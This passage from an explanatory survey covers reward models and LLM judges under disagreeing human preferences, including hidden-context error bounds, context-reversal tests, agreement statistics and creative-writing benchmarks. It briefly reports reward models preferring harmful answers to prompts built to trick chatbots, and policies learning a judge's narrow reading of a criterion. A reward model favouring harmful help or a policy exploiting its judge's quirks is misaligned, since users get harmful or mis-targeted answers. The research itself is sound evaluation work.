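The researchers tested this on an Anthropic dataset in which half the comparisons reward helpfulness and the other half harmlessness. They merged the halves without labeling which comparisons came from which. The r² was 0.89 for helpfulness alone and 0.77 for harmlessness alone, but 0.53 for the merged data, so the method detected the missing context. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help, a standard reward model trained on the merged data preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time. A distributional model that scored each answer by the bottom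 1% of its range did so 13% of the time, and was only slightly less accurate at judging helpfulness.

That kind of caution suits safety better than clarity. Suppose a distributional model had somehow learned the true utilities in the vaccine example, where the explanation each reader likes less has a utility of 0. Answer A would have a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of about 1, and answer B a mean of 1.6 and a standard deviation of about 2. Penalising the spread would put A first again, because B's large benefit to a minority widens its spread. Scoring by the mean would favour B, which the novices like less. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) points out that a distribution leaves the hidden context implicit. It can show that readers disagree, but not which explanation to give the person who is asking.

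Even so, a flag would improve on ordinary reward models. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several annotators judged each pair of answers. One standard model, trained to predict the annotators' 1-to-5 ratings, gave the two answers an average reward gap of 1.57 when annotators agreed on the winner and 1.34 when they strongly preferred opposite answers. Bradley-Terry models were similarly decisive about divided pairs. A distributional model trained on every annotator's judgement better distinguished divided pairs from agreed ones.

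### Splitting the error in two

Pitis and colleagues propose making the context explicit. In their model, a user has an intent i, and an answer y has utility u(i, y) for that intent. The prompt x only partly specifies the intent. "Explain how a vaccine works" could come from a novice or an expert, so the prompt leaves a probability distribution over intents. A context z, such as "the reader is a novice", narrows that distribution. Given the context, choices between answers follow the Bradley-Terry formula.

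Let Δ_z be the true utility difference between two answers in context z, and p_z the probability of that context given the prompt. The overall difference Δ is the average over contexts. A reward model has its own estimates of both, marked here with hats:

$$\Delta = \sum_z p_z \Delta_z, \qquad \hat\Delta = \sum_z \hat p_z \hat\Delta_z$$

To find the error, subtract the second from the first, then add and subtract $\sum_z p_z \hat\Delta_z$:

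$$\Delta - \hat\Delta = \sum_z p_z\big(\Delta_z - \hat\Delta_z\big) + \sum_z \big(p_z - \hat p_z\big)\hat\Delta_z$$

The absolute value of a sum is never larger than the sum of the absolute values, so

$$|\Delta - \hat\Delta| \;\le\; \underbrace{\sum_z p_z\,|\Delta_z - \hat\Delta_z|}_{\text{predicting preference in context}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_z |\hat\Delta_z|\,|p_z - \hat p_z|}_{\text{inferring the context}}$$

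In the vaccine example, suppose the reward model predicts the preferences of novices and experts exactly, which makes the first term zero, but estimates that 70% of readers are novices when the true share is 60%. The second term is 2 × 0.1 + 4 × 0.1 = 0.6. The model estimates the overall difference as 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 4 = +0.2 when the true value is −0.4, so it picks the wrong answer. If the model must serve one particular reader, mistaking an expert for a novice produces a much larger error of 6.

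Two extremes show how the terms trade off. If developers use no context, there is nothing to infer, and all the error comes from predicting preference from the prompt. If the context is "the preferred answer is B", predicting preference is trivial, but inferring the context is as hard as writing the right answer. Pitis and colleagues conjecture that useful contexts lie in between, where one fact settles many comparisons. For the two-day trip, a note about a pushchair is relevant to every plan anyone might write, whereas a choice between two plans mostly provides information about those two.

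If models can already predict preferences well once they have the context, annotators should spend less time ranking answers to ambiguous prompts and more time recording what the prompts leave out. In a small experiment that supports this, GPT-4 Turbo played five invented users and labelled a test set of preferences for each. A reward model trained to use context agreed with those labels 53% of the time without a user profile, 76% with a profile that GPT-4 Turbo had inferred from 32 of the user's choices, and 80% with the full profile. Real users are less consistent than invented ones, so this approach may save annotators less time in practice.

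### Tests in which the context flips the winner

The argument depends on reward models using the context. To test this, Pitis and colleagues built Reasonable Preference Reversal (RPR), a dataset of over 20,000 items in which a second context reverses the preference. One prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One answer covers nutrition and history, and the other the economics of the food industry. The first should win under the criterion "Incorporates verified nutritional facts and historical data about pineapple and pizza", and the second should win under a criterion about economic impact. A scorer that ignores the context gets exactly one of the two right, so it can't do better than 50% overall.

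The context comes either as a criterion like this one or as a scenario, such as a student preparing for a business competition, from which the scorer has to work out what the person wants. These are the 2024 results, as the percentage of preferences each scorer got right:

| Scorer | No context | Criterion | Scenario |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UltraRM, 13B reward model | 52 | 88 | 77 |
| Mistral RM, 7B reward model | 51 | 87 | 75 |
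| Mistral RM fine-tuned on context | 51 | 99 | 96 |
| Llama 3 Instruct, 70B | 52 | 93 | 81 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 90 | 75 |
| People, 100 samples | – | 97 | 95 |

Reward models could use a stated criterion fairly well, even without special training. They did worse when they had to infer the criterion from a situation, which is closer to the case of the traveller who mentions a bad knee. Some also failed to follow instructions that conflicted with their usual preferences. Given a context with a request for bad examples and an instruction to rate poor answers higher, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 still preferred the normally better answer in 87% of pairs from one test set.

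The reversal items are also less ambiguous than real requests. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the criteria and the answers together, then filtered out items where the criteria didn't clearly decide the winner. On real votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two chatbots' answers, the fine-tuned model agreed with the user 77% of the time without context and 78% with a context that GPT-4 guessed from the prompt and the answers. Agreement reached 91% only when GPT-4 saw the user's choice before writing the context, which is close to telling the model the preferred answer.

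Later tests on similar tasks had mixed results. Jia, Song and colleagues (2025), in *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling*, took 10,794 real votes on creative and everyday requests and had GPT-4o write criteria that would justify each possible verdict. Without criteria, seven reward models matched the voters only 60 to 69% of the time. On unfamiliar topics, GPT-4.1 was 96% accurate when the criteria agreed with the original vote and 89% when they opposed it, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was 95% and 83% accurate. The popular preference therefore still affected verdicts when the criteria ruled it out. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on both kinds of criteria scored about 97% on each. However, GPT-4o had derived the criteria from the answers, which made them unusually easy to apply.

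*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) made the comparison harder. For each task, language models wrote four answers that differed in qualities such as formality, length and technicality, then wrote a separate request to suit each answer best. For example, one definition of armed robbery suits someone who wants precise legal wording, and another suits a safety workshop for teenagers. Among 24 reward models, the highest accuracy was 70% when choosing between two answers and 49% when choosing among four, where guessing would give 25%. These figures aren't directly comparable with the RPR results, but they show that reward models in 2026 still often missed preferences expressed in the request itself.

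Other experiments change only the context and measure how often the verdict changes with it. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of rubric criteria for 1,000 medical conversations, and the verdict flipped in only 17% of cases with Gemma and 32% with LLaMA. A small model wrote the reversed criteria and may have got some wrong, but the researchers checked them by hand, so bad reversals are unlikely to explain most of the failures. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) gave reward models a user's past choices, then swapped the preferred and rejected answers. Predictions rarely changed, although the examples did help the models, apparently by providing cues such as the topics the user had asked about. Preferences of particular users are harder still, and *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) found that no model scored above 76% on them.

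Training can correct much of this, as it did for the two fine-tuned models, when the data require the model to use the context. *Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis* (2026) describes a way to produce such data. One judge scores a set of answers with the criterion, and another scores them without it. The method discards prompts where the criterion makes little difference to the scores, and favours pairs in which the criterion explains why one answer won.

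Another approach learns several reward functions from ordinary pooled pairs and uses a little context to choose between them. In *MiCRo*, Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025) proved that a single Bradley-Terry model can't eliminate its error on a population whose groups have different preferences, and that this error can grow as the groups diverge. On RPR pairs that test clarity, a single reward function trained on pairs from all the criteria picked the preferred response 47% of the time. Their mixture reached 92% after seeing 50 examples with context per criterion. But a pooled reward can also do well on a criterion that its training pairs happen to favor. A single function trained on a large general dataset scored 87% on clarity, though only 61% on user-friendliness.

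### Which disagreements would context remove?

Stating the context helps only with disagreements that come from missing facts. Zhang and colleagues found that annotators preferred opposite answers in 39% of pairs in the MultiPref dataset and 24% in HelpSteer2. They sorted samples of these pairs by the cause of the disagreement. A pair can have several causes, so the shares add up to more than 100%. The last column is an interpretation of their categories.

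| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 | Would context settle it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Request has several valid readings | 20% | 22% | Mostly |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% | Mostly |
| Length | 38% | 44% | Partly |
| Format | 20% | 32% | Partly |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% | Only by naming the person |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% | No |

The vaccine example belongs under technical level, where a few words about the reader would settle the disagreement. Length is the most common cause of disagreement and is harder to classify. In one example, the user asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two answers are 356 and 53 words long. Someone in a shop probably wants the short one, but two people in the same shop can still differ in how much they like to read. The RPR results provide little evidence on this, because Pitis and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo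 to avoid criteria such as "level of detail" and "simplicity".

Existing classifications of disagreement don't fully make this distinction. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) separates noise, which comes from mistakes or unclear guidelines, from signal, which comes from annotators' own beliefs and experience. An expert's preference for technical terms counts as signal, but the disagreement it causes ends once everyone knows who the reader is. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) distinguishes causes in the data, the task and the annotator, and notes that they interact because people from different groups may resolve the same ambiguous text differently. A disagreement that looks like a difference in taste may therefore disappear when the request is clearer, so it isn't safe to infer the cause from a split vote alone.

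The value of context also depends on whether each reader can get a different answer. A chatbot that knows who is asking about vaccines can give novices explanation A and experts explanation B. Readers then gain an average of 2.8 units over the explanation they like less, compared with 1.6 if everyone gets B and 1.2 if everyone gets A. A printed leaflet has to use one version, so some readers will get the explanation they like less even if the developer knows the readership. But knowing the readership lets the developer decide openly whether to follow the majority or the mean. With the pooled data, that choice was built into the Bradley-Terry formula.

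## How can a judge be tested when people disagree?

A developer who has decided whose preferences to follow can write them into a judge's instructions, but still has to check whether the judge applies them as people would. Researchers usually test this by asking several people to rate a sample of answers, pooling the ratings into one label per answer, often by majority vote or median, and measuring how often the judge gives the same label. Outvoted raters have usually made a mistake when the task is arithmetic, but when it is rating whether a trip is unhurried, they may have understood the word differently, and the pooled label hides this.

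### Agreement and chance

Percentage agreement is the share of items that get the same label from both sides. It can look high just because one label is common. Suppose a judge and a panel of people each decide whether 100 travel plans are clear:

| | Panel: clear | Panel: unclear |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge: clear | 82 | 8 |
| Judge: unclear | 8 | 2 |

They agree on 84 plans. But both call 90% of the plans clear, so if they had handed out their labels at random they would still have agreed 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With observed agreement $p_o$ and chance agreement $p_e$,

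$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.84 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.11$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The judge identified only two of the ten plans that the panel thought unclear. A judge that called every plan clear would agree with the panel more often, on 90% of plans, but its kappa would be 0.

The same raw agreement rate can mean much more when the labels are balanced. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable behaviour in AI systems, reports a typical check of its judge on 90 responses, each labelled by two people. The judge agreed with them 86.7% of the time, with a kappa of 0.71, which implies chance agreement of only about 54%. Two people agreed with each other 88.9% of the time, with a kappa of 0.76.

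A weighted kappa counts near misses on a scale from 1 to 5 as partial agreement. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), a judge exactly matched the pooled human score on a five-level scale only 66.7% of the time, but the weighted kappa was 0.84, within the 0.74 to 0.90 range for pairs of human experts.

Krippendorff's alpha does a similar job for any number of raters, which is why *Tiny Moves* (2026) uses it. If $D_o$ is the disagreement observed and $D_e$ the disagreement expected by chance, then

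$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

On an ordered scale, ratings of 1 and 4 count as more disagreement than ratings of 1 and 2. A negative alpha means that raters agree less than they would by chance.

*Beyond correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) points out that researchers designed these statistics to check how reliable human raters are. Alpha assumes that the raters are interchangeable, and chance correction deals with random errors. A judge's errors tend to be systematic, such as always marking the longer explanation as clearer, and an agreement statistic cannot detect that.

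### Why pooled labels flatter a judge

Researchers usually compare how well the judge agrees with people to how well people agree with each other. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) gives the common reasoning that human agreement is the practical ceiling on subjective rubrics, since nobody can expect a judge to agree with raters more than they agree among themselves. But it compares the judge with the consensus of three raters, and each rater with one other person. A consensus is easier to match because pooling cancels some individual quirks.

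The difference can be large. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, reanalysed ratings from SummEval, a set of 1,600 news summaries. Two experts' ratings of a summary's coherence correlated at about 0.56. The Spearman-Brown formula turns this single-rater reliability $R_1$ into the reliability of the average of k raters:

$$R_k = \frac{kR_1}{1 + (k-1)R_1}$$

For three experts this gives 0.79, and its square root, about 0.89, is the highest correlation a judge could reach with their average. A judge that correlated at 0.60 with the average would seem to beat the experts' 0.56 but would fall far short of 0.89.

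Agreement with the majority label overstates a judge's quality most on the items that people dispute. Elangovan and colleagues used a dataset in which five people had labelled whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Overall, people agreed with each other at an alpha of 0.70, and Claude 3 Sonnet agreed with their majority at 0.72, so the judge looked as good as a person. On the 58% of items where all five people agreed, the judge reached only 0.83. On the most disputed 16%, people agreed with each other at 0.04, while the judge agreed with the majority at 0.37. Even a coin toss can seem to agree with people more than they agree with each other, because it always matches one of two people who give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question.

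Splitting the items this way exposes the problem, but it doesn't tell researchers how well a person would have done at the judge's task. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, added that comparison. They reanalysed three sets of ratings from software engineering, taking the judge that each original study had found best:

- 1,163 summaries of code, with three raters each and GPT-4-turbo as the judge
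- 400 commit messages, the notes in which programmers describe a change to their code, with six raters each and GPT-4 as the judge
- 124 pieces of Java code, with nine students rating how readable each one was and Mistral Large as the judge

They grouped the items by how closely the raters agreed. In the top group of commit messages, for example, all six raters gave identical scores, while in the bottom group the scores were at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Within each group, they held out one rater at a time and measured agreement with the median of the others, so that the held-out rater and the judge were both compared with a pooled label. All figures below are alphas.

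| Items | Judge with pooled label | People with each other | Held-out person with the rest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Readability, all | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| Readability, most agreed (48%) | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.56 |
| Commit message explains why, all | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Same, unanimous (21%) | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Same, most disputed (50%) | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Python summary is adequate, all | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
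| Same, most disputed (12%) | 0.41 | −0.02 | −0.02 |

On readability, the closest of these criteria to clarity, Mistral Large scores 0.28 and people score 0.23 in the usual comparison. Mistral Large scores lower than a held-out person, but with only 124 items, that overall gap is not statistically significant. For disputed commit messages, most of GPT-4's lead disappears with the fairer baseline, and the rest could be chance. GPT-4 did keep a small, significant lead of 0.07 when the researchers compared it with individual raters without any pooling.

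GPT-4-turbo's lead on disputed summaries remains under the fairer baseline, but it comes from how the summaries were selected. Researchers chose them because their raters disagreed, which necessarily lowers those raters' agreement, and the judge's score played no part in the choice. He and colleagues tested this by holding out one rater to stand in for the judge and selecting the summaries on which the other two disagreed. The held-out rater led the other two by 0.39 in Python and 0.48 in Java, while GPT-4-turbo led by only 0.30 and 0.26 on the same items. Since an ordinary rater also gets a lead on this test, such a lead can't show that a judge is better than human raters.

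Newer models didn't consistently do better. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 scored between 0.17 and 0.19 on readability, below Mistral Large. Their prompts came word for word from the original studies, so better ones might have helped. CodeVisionary and SE-Jury, which each combine several verdicts from a smaller model, scored 0.52 and 0.46 on readability, about as high as a held-out person. But SE-Jury scored −0.04 on whether commit messages explain why, so a method that does well on one criterion may do badly on another.

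He and colleagues also propose a single score, Human-Ceiling Agreement, for ranking judges. For item i, let $C_i$ be the average distance between two people's ratings, $D_i$ the average distance between the judge and a person, and $D_i^{rnd}$ the same distance for a scorer that draws ratings at random in the proportions people used overall. Then

$$\text{HCA} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,(D_i^{rnd} - D_i)}{\sum_i w_i\,(D_i^{rnd} - C_i)}, \qquad w_i = \max(0,\; D_i^{rnd} - C_i)$$

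On HCA, random scoring gets 0 and human agreement gets 1. If three raters give a plan 5, 5 and 5, and all five scores are equally common overall, the plan has a weight of 2. If they give it 1, 3 and 5, their scores are further apart than random scores would be, so its weight is 0. This weighting makes rankings steadier, but a developer who wants to reward "unhurried" should be wary of it, because the policy will also be rewarded on disputed plans, which HCA mostly leaves out.

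### When one person would accept two ratings

Even a held-out person is measured against a single label. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, study cases where no single label is right because the instruction can be read in several ways. One rater may consider two ratings correct. For example, a rater asked whether a Saturday plan with three sights and long tram rides is "unhurried" could answer "yes" if the word refers to the number of stops, or "no" if it refers to the time spent getting around. A rater who notices both readings still has to choose one answer, and the data don't record that the other also seemed correct.

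Guerdan and colleagues call this format forced choice. The alternative is to let raters mark every answer they find reasonable, which gives a "response set". Their model connects the two. Suppose that 40% of raters accept only "yes" for the Saturday plan, 30% accept only "no" and 30% accept both. If the last group ticks "yes" half the time when forced to choose, the share of "yes" is

$$P(\text{yes}) = 0.40 + 0.5 \times 0.30 = 0.55$$

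Over repeated runs, a judge's response sets might match the raters' exactly, but the judge might answer "no" whenever both answers are reasonable. It would then say "yes" 40% of the time. The standard test would count an error because the panel's majority label is "yes" and the judge's is "no", although they differ only in how they choose when both answers are reasonable. A second judge might accept only "yes" in 55% of runs and only "no" in 45%. It would match the forced choices perfectly but fail to show that nearly a third of people would accept either answer.

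No amount of forced-choice data can separate these cases, because many combinations of firm and undecided raters produce the observed 0.55. Guerdan and colleagues prove that the response sets can be recovered only if the task is "fully specified", meaning that its options cover every combination a rater might accept. For a yes-or-no question, it is enough to add "maybe" and instruct raters to choose it whenever both "yes" and "no" are reasonable.

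Where that isn't practical, they recommend collecting response sets and measuring the squared error between the share of raters who accept each answer and the judge's share, averaged over items. For the Saturday plan, 70% of raters accept "yes" and 60% accept "no", so the first judge has an error of 0 and the second has an error of (0.70 − 0.55)² + (0.60 − 0.45)² = 0.045. Researchers who already have forced choices can collect both formats for a small subset, about 100 items in the experiments, to estimate how raters break ties. With forced choices alone, the best measure was usually the KL divergence of the judge's distribution of answers from the human one, which, unlike a majority vote, takes into account how the raters split.

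The shares also let a developer decide openly how to treat cases where raters disagree. A cautious developer might count a plan as unhurried only if at least 80% of raters would accept "yes" as an answer.

Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks and found that judges picked by standard validation performed as much as 31% worse than judges picked with response sets. In an earlier version of the paper, which covered eight models, Mistral Small came closest to human decisions about what to filter out in a task on toxic comments, but forced-choice validation ranked it second from last.

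The 31% is a worst case and rests partly on simulation. The existing datasets had no human response sets, so the researchers varied how often people who chose one answer would also have accepted the other, using the range they had measured in language models. For the fluency of summaries, that range was about 0.1 to 0.53. When they set the human rate below about 0.2, the KL measure picked judges nearly as good as those picked using response sets. How much a developer loses by making raters choose a single answer about qualities such as "clear" or "unhurried" therefore depends on how often people would accept both answers, which the researchers did not measure.

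### Which people?

The choice of raters can matter more than the choice of statistic. In SummEval, three experts and five crowdworkers rated the same summaries on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Narayanan scored the summaries with Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model. Averaged over the four criteria, its scores correlated at 0.55 with the experts' and 0.04 with the crowdworkers'.

Each crowdworker's ratings correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the others, so the crowdworkers weren't answering at random. A weak judge doesn't explain the low agreement with the crowd either, since the experts predicted the crowd's ratings no better than the model did. Moving from a model with 0.5 billion parameters to one with 32 billion also raised agreement with experts from 0.13 to 0.55, while agreement with the crowd stayed near zero. Each panel was reliable in that its members agreed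 with one another, but the two panels can't have been measuring the same quality. Narayanan doesn't claim to know which was right or why they differed. The experts saw one another's first scores before rating a second time, so expertise may not fully explain the difference.

The crowd's ratings varied with the news article being summarised, but not detectably with which of 16 systems wrote the summary. This matters for training because GRPO compares answers to the same prompt, so a tendency to rate every summary of one article highly cancels out. A judge could agree well with people across a mixed test set by recognising which prompts tend to get good answers, and still be poor at ranking eight plans for one traveller.

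### The ambiguity-collapse objection

Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, raise an objection that better statistics wouldn't remove. They use "ambiguity collapse" for cases where a model settles on one of a term's several legitimate meanings, bypassing the deliberation people would normally go through to decide what it means. One of their examples is a rubric OpenAI published for grading political bias in ChatGPT, which relies on terms such as "legitimate viewpoints" and "appropriate coverage" that different political traditions understand differently. The judge has to choose a reading of these terms to give a score, but the score then looks like the neutral application of a rule.

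People also settle ambiguities, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that a court or a medical body does so under its own name, gives reasons and can face an appeal, whereas a model applies its interpretation at scale with none of these safeguards. In reinforcement learning, the policy also learns the judge's interpretation. If the judge takes "clear" to mean "short", the policy learns to write short explanations for everyone, and the reward curve doesn't show that "clear" could have meant something else.

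Elangovan and colleagues found that on the most disputed items, where agreement among people was 0.04, agreement among Claude 3 Sonnet's repeated labels was 0.93. The comparison is a little unfair because it sets one model asked many times against five different people, and one person asked many times might also be consistent. Still, a developer who looked only at the judge's output would see almost no sign that people disagreed about these items.

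Training needs the judge to interpret a criterion consistently. If the judge counted sights for one plan and tram rides for the next, the advantages in a GRPO group would mix two standards and the policy would learn neither. Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that models must often choose one interpretation to be useful, but they object to treating consistency as the whole solution. They discuss an experiment by a different He and colleagues, in which several models applied rules that Anthropic had written for its own models. The models disagreed about what benefits humanity in 85% of scenarios, and that team proposed refining the rules until they agreed. Gur-Arieh and colleagues think agreement could be worse, because it would suggest that only one interpretation had ever been reasonable. Judges may not be consistent anyway. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) documents judges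 giving different scores to the same text from one run to the next.

Another reply is that a rubric states how a term is being interpreted. If it defines "unhurried" as at most three sights and an hour for lunch, a traveller can see that definition and dispute it. This works better for terms with several distinct meanings than for vague terms, which still have borderline cases.

A rubric can also leave out how much each quality counts. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, had 21 models compare pairs of answers overall and on 87 separate attributes, such as clarity and level of detail. When two judges picked different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons, after excluding two judges with a strong position bias and any verdict that changed with the order of the answers. In a small test with 21 disputed cases, seven people agreed on 92.8% of attribute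 comparisons but only 57.6% of overall winners. Much of the disagreement about which answer is better therefore comes from how much weight each quality gets, and a prompt that lists criteria and asks for one verdict leaves that weighting to the judge. A reward that adds up separate marks with published weights avoids this problem, but it still depends on the marks, and the judges agreed much less on some attributes, such as 68.4% for the quality of an answer's strategy.

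The reply from consistency is right that training needs a stable reward, but a stable reward doesn't require a single reading. A judge could mark a plan under several stated readings of "unhurried", and the reward could be the share of readings under which the plan passes. The model being trained would get one stable number, and the developer would have a record of where the readings diverge. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a similar check in content moderation, where a model applies several paraphrases of one moderation policy and sends a case to people when the verdicts conflict. The objection still holds against a rubric that says only "the plan is unhurried" and a developer who takes the judge's steady answers as evidence that the question was settled.

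### What a validation report should contain

For a criterion like "unhurried", a developer would need to publish more than one agreement figure:

- The instructions that the raters and the judge received, including any definitions, and the weights that turn separate marks into a score.
- Who the raters were, what they knew about the traveller, and each person's individual ratings, so that others can pool them differently.
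- How often raters chose "maybe" or accepted more than one answer.
- Raw agreement, the frequency of each label, and kappa or alpha with a confidence interval.
- The same results for agreed and disputed items separately, next to those of a held-out person. He and colleagues' method needs at least four raters for a useful baseline, and six if one half of the panel is to sort the items and the other half to score them.
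- Agreement on answers to the same prompt, which is what GRPO uses.
- How often the verdict changes when the judge runs again or gets a paraphrase of the criterion.

Few existing datasets allow all of this. Narayanan checked 13 resources for validating judges and found that hardly any release ratings from two identifiable groups on the same items. The report should still include disputed items, even though the judge can't be marked right or wrong on them. The developer can show what share of people accept each answer and which answer gets the highest reward.

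## How well do reward models track quality in writing?

Creative writing is a hard test for a reward model, because two stories can be fluent, correct and on topic while readers still clearly prefer one of them. Many test sets make the choice easier by including answers with factual errors or answers that ignore instructions. A reward model can do well on those sets by spotting such faults, without recognising what makes one text better than another when neither has them.

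### Pairs without obvious faults

Ying, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, built a test called WritingPreferenceBench to remove that shortcut. Two writing instructors drafted tasks in 51 categories, from poems and scripts to cover letters, and 20 language models each wrote five answers per task. An automatic filter discarded about 15% of the answers for bad grammar, factual inconsistencies or clear departures from the task. Trained annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3, with 2 for competent but predictable writing and 3 for work creative enough to publish. The researchers kept a pair only if at least two of three annotators preferred the same answer, the scores differed by at least a point, and the answers didn't differ greatly in length. This left 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs in eight genres.

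The table gives the pairwise accuracy of the seven reward models they tested, in percent.

| Reward model | Output | English | Chinese |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AceMath-7B | Score only | 46.8 | 53.5 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Score only | 62.6 | 55.6 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | Score only | 53.1 | 52.0 |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | Score only | 46.8 | 51.2 |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | Reasoning, then verdict | 56.8 | 50.3 |
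| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | Reasoning, then verdict | 62.5 | 62.6 |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | Reasoning, then verdict | 81.8 | 73.3 |

The four scalar models average 52.7% over both languages, and 14 language models prompted as judges average 53.9%. The three generative reward models average about 65%, with scores from 50.3% to 81.8%. For comparison with the lower averages, the paper's abstract gives 81.8% for generative reward models, which is one model's score in one language.

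Ying and colleagues' results give little support to their suggestion that judging style may require explicit reasoning. The two generative models with 7 billion parameters both reason before giving a verdict, but their English scores differ by 25 points. Among the prompted judges, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 48.1% in English, while Doubao-1.5-Pro, which doesn't have a reasoning mode, scored 68.7%.

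The scalar average includes two questionable sets of results. AceMath's developers built it to score mathematics, so there is little reason to expect it to judge poetry well. Its English results also match Skywork-Gemma's in every genre but one, where they differ by one point, which suggests a copying error. Without these two models, the average rises to about 55%, which is still poor.

Not every scalar model performed at chance, although the researchers call their average indistinguishable from it. Guessing on the 1,200 English pairs would nearly always score between 47% and 53%, so RM-Mistral's 62.6% reflects a modest but real ability. On the 600 Chinese pairs, o3 scored 42.0%, which is too low to be guessing and means it tended to pick the answer the annotators liked less.

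The swings between genres are smaller than they look. Skywork-Gemma scored 81.8% on Chinese poetry and AceMath 18.2%, but nearly every model's score on Chinese poetry is a multiple of one eleventh, so the genre apparently has only 11 pairs, and AceMath got two of them right. An ordinary reader would miss some pairs too, because a pair could be included even if one of its three annotators disagreed, and some of that disagreement is personal taste.

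Newer judges have done only slightly better. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested eight judges, including GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.6, on 263 of the pairs. The judges averaged 57.7% with a plain prompt and 57.8% with a rubric. The best, Qwen3-32B with reasoning switched on, reached 64%. These tests don't include the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better.

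Part of the weakness comes from the order in which a judge reads the answers. When the researchers swapped the two answers, DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose the same position again, and so contradicted itself, on 62% of pairs. Kimi-K2.6 did so on only 10.6%. The researchers averaged accuracy over both orders, so each contradictory pair counts as half right. If q is the share of contradictory pairs and a is the accuracy on the others, then

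$$\text{accuracy} = (1-q)\,a + \frac{q}{2}$$

DeepSeek-V4-Flash's overall accuracy of 58.4% implies that it was right on about 72% of the pairs where its verdicts were consistent. The same calculation gives Kimi-K2.6 only about 57%. The two have similar overall scores, but a developer who discards contradictory verdicts would get much better labels from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, while losing most of the pairs.

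### Training on stories

None of these judges had been trained specifically on what readers like. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) provides data for such training from a Reddit forum where users write stories in response to prompts and vote on each other's work. In each pair of stories, the one with more votes counts as preferred. The dataset includes only pairs in which the preferred story was posted later, and so had less time to collect votes, and in which the gap in votes was at least 25%. It has 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 for testing.

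The best prompted judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with the votes on 73% of the test pairs. A scalar reward model with 8 billion parameters reached 78% after training on the stories, and so did a generative model that names the winner without reasoning. Training the generative model to imitate GPT-4.1's reasoning lowered its accuracy to 72%.

Small models gain the most from this data. In *UniCreative* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a judge with 0.6 billion parameters rose from 47.7% to 72.8% on LitBench, and one with 8 billion rose from 68.8% to 80.7%. According to the table's caption, the labels are verdicts of proprietary judges, but they are probably the Reddit votes, since the same table gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet 73.1%, close to what Fein and colleagues found.

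Training on a broader mix of tasks helps less than specialist training. In *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained judges on 60,000 pairs covering code, mathematics, safety and writing, a fifth of which had critiques written by people. Their 12-billion-parameter judge improved from 67.0% to 69.6% on LitBench, and from 59.6% to 65.2% on a second test of writing quality. It still scored well below the smaller specialist models on LitBench, even though its training data included LitBench stories.

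*StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) used a harder test, in which the reward model must pick the best of four stories and guessing scores 25%. The best existing model, GPT-4o, scored 66.3%, and four of the eight scalar reward models scored below 25%. Training on about 100,000 pairs raised an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model from 53.5% to 75.0% and a Llama model of the same size from 24.3% to 61.4%. Four language models proposed most of the test labels and people then checked them, so these scores may partly reflect agreement with other models.

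These results show that training on stories improves accuracy on stories of the same kind, but during fine-tuning the reward model has to score the policy's own writing. Fein and colleagues tested their scalar model on machine-written stories, using GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o to write 64 for each of 40 prompts. The model ranked each set of 64, and between 10 and 13 people compared the top-ranked story with the bottom-ranked one. They chose the top-ranked story 56.4% of the time. If the model ranked these stories as accurately as the Reddit ones, readers should have chosen the top story out of 64 over the bottom one more often. Disagreement among readers also pulls this figure towards 50%, so it doesn't mean that the model ranked only 56% of the pairs correctly.

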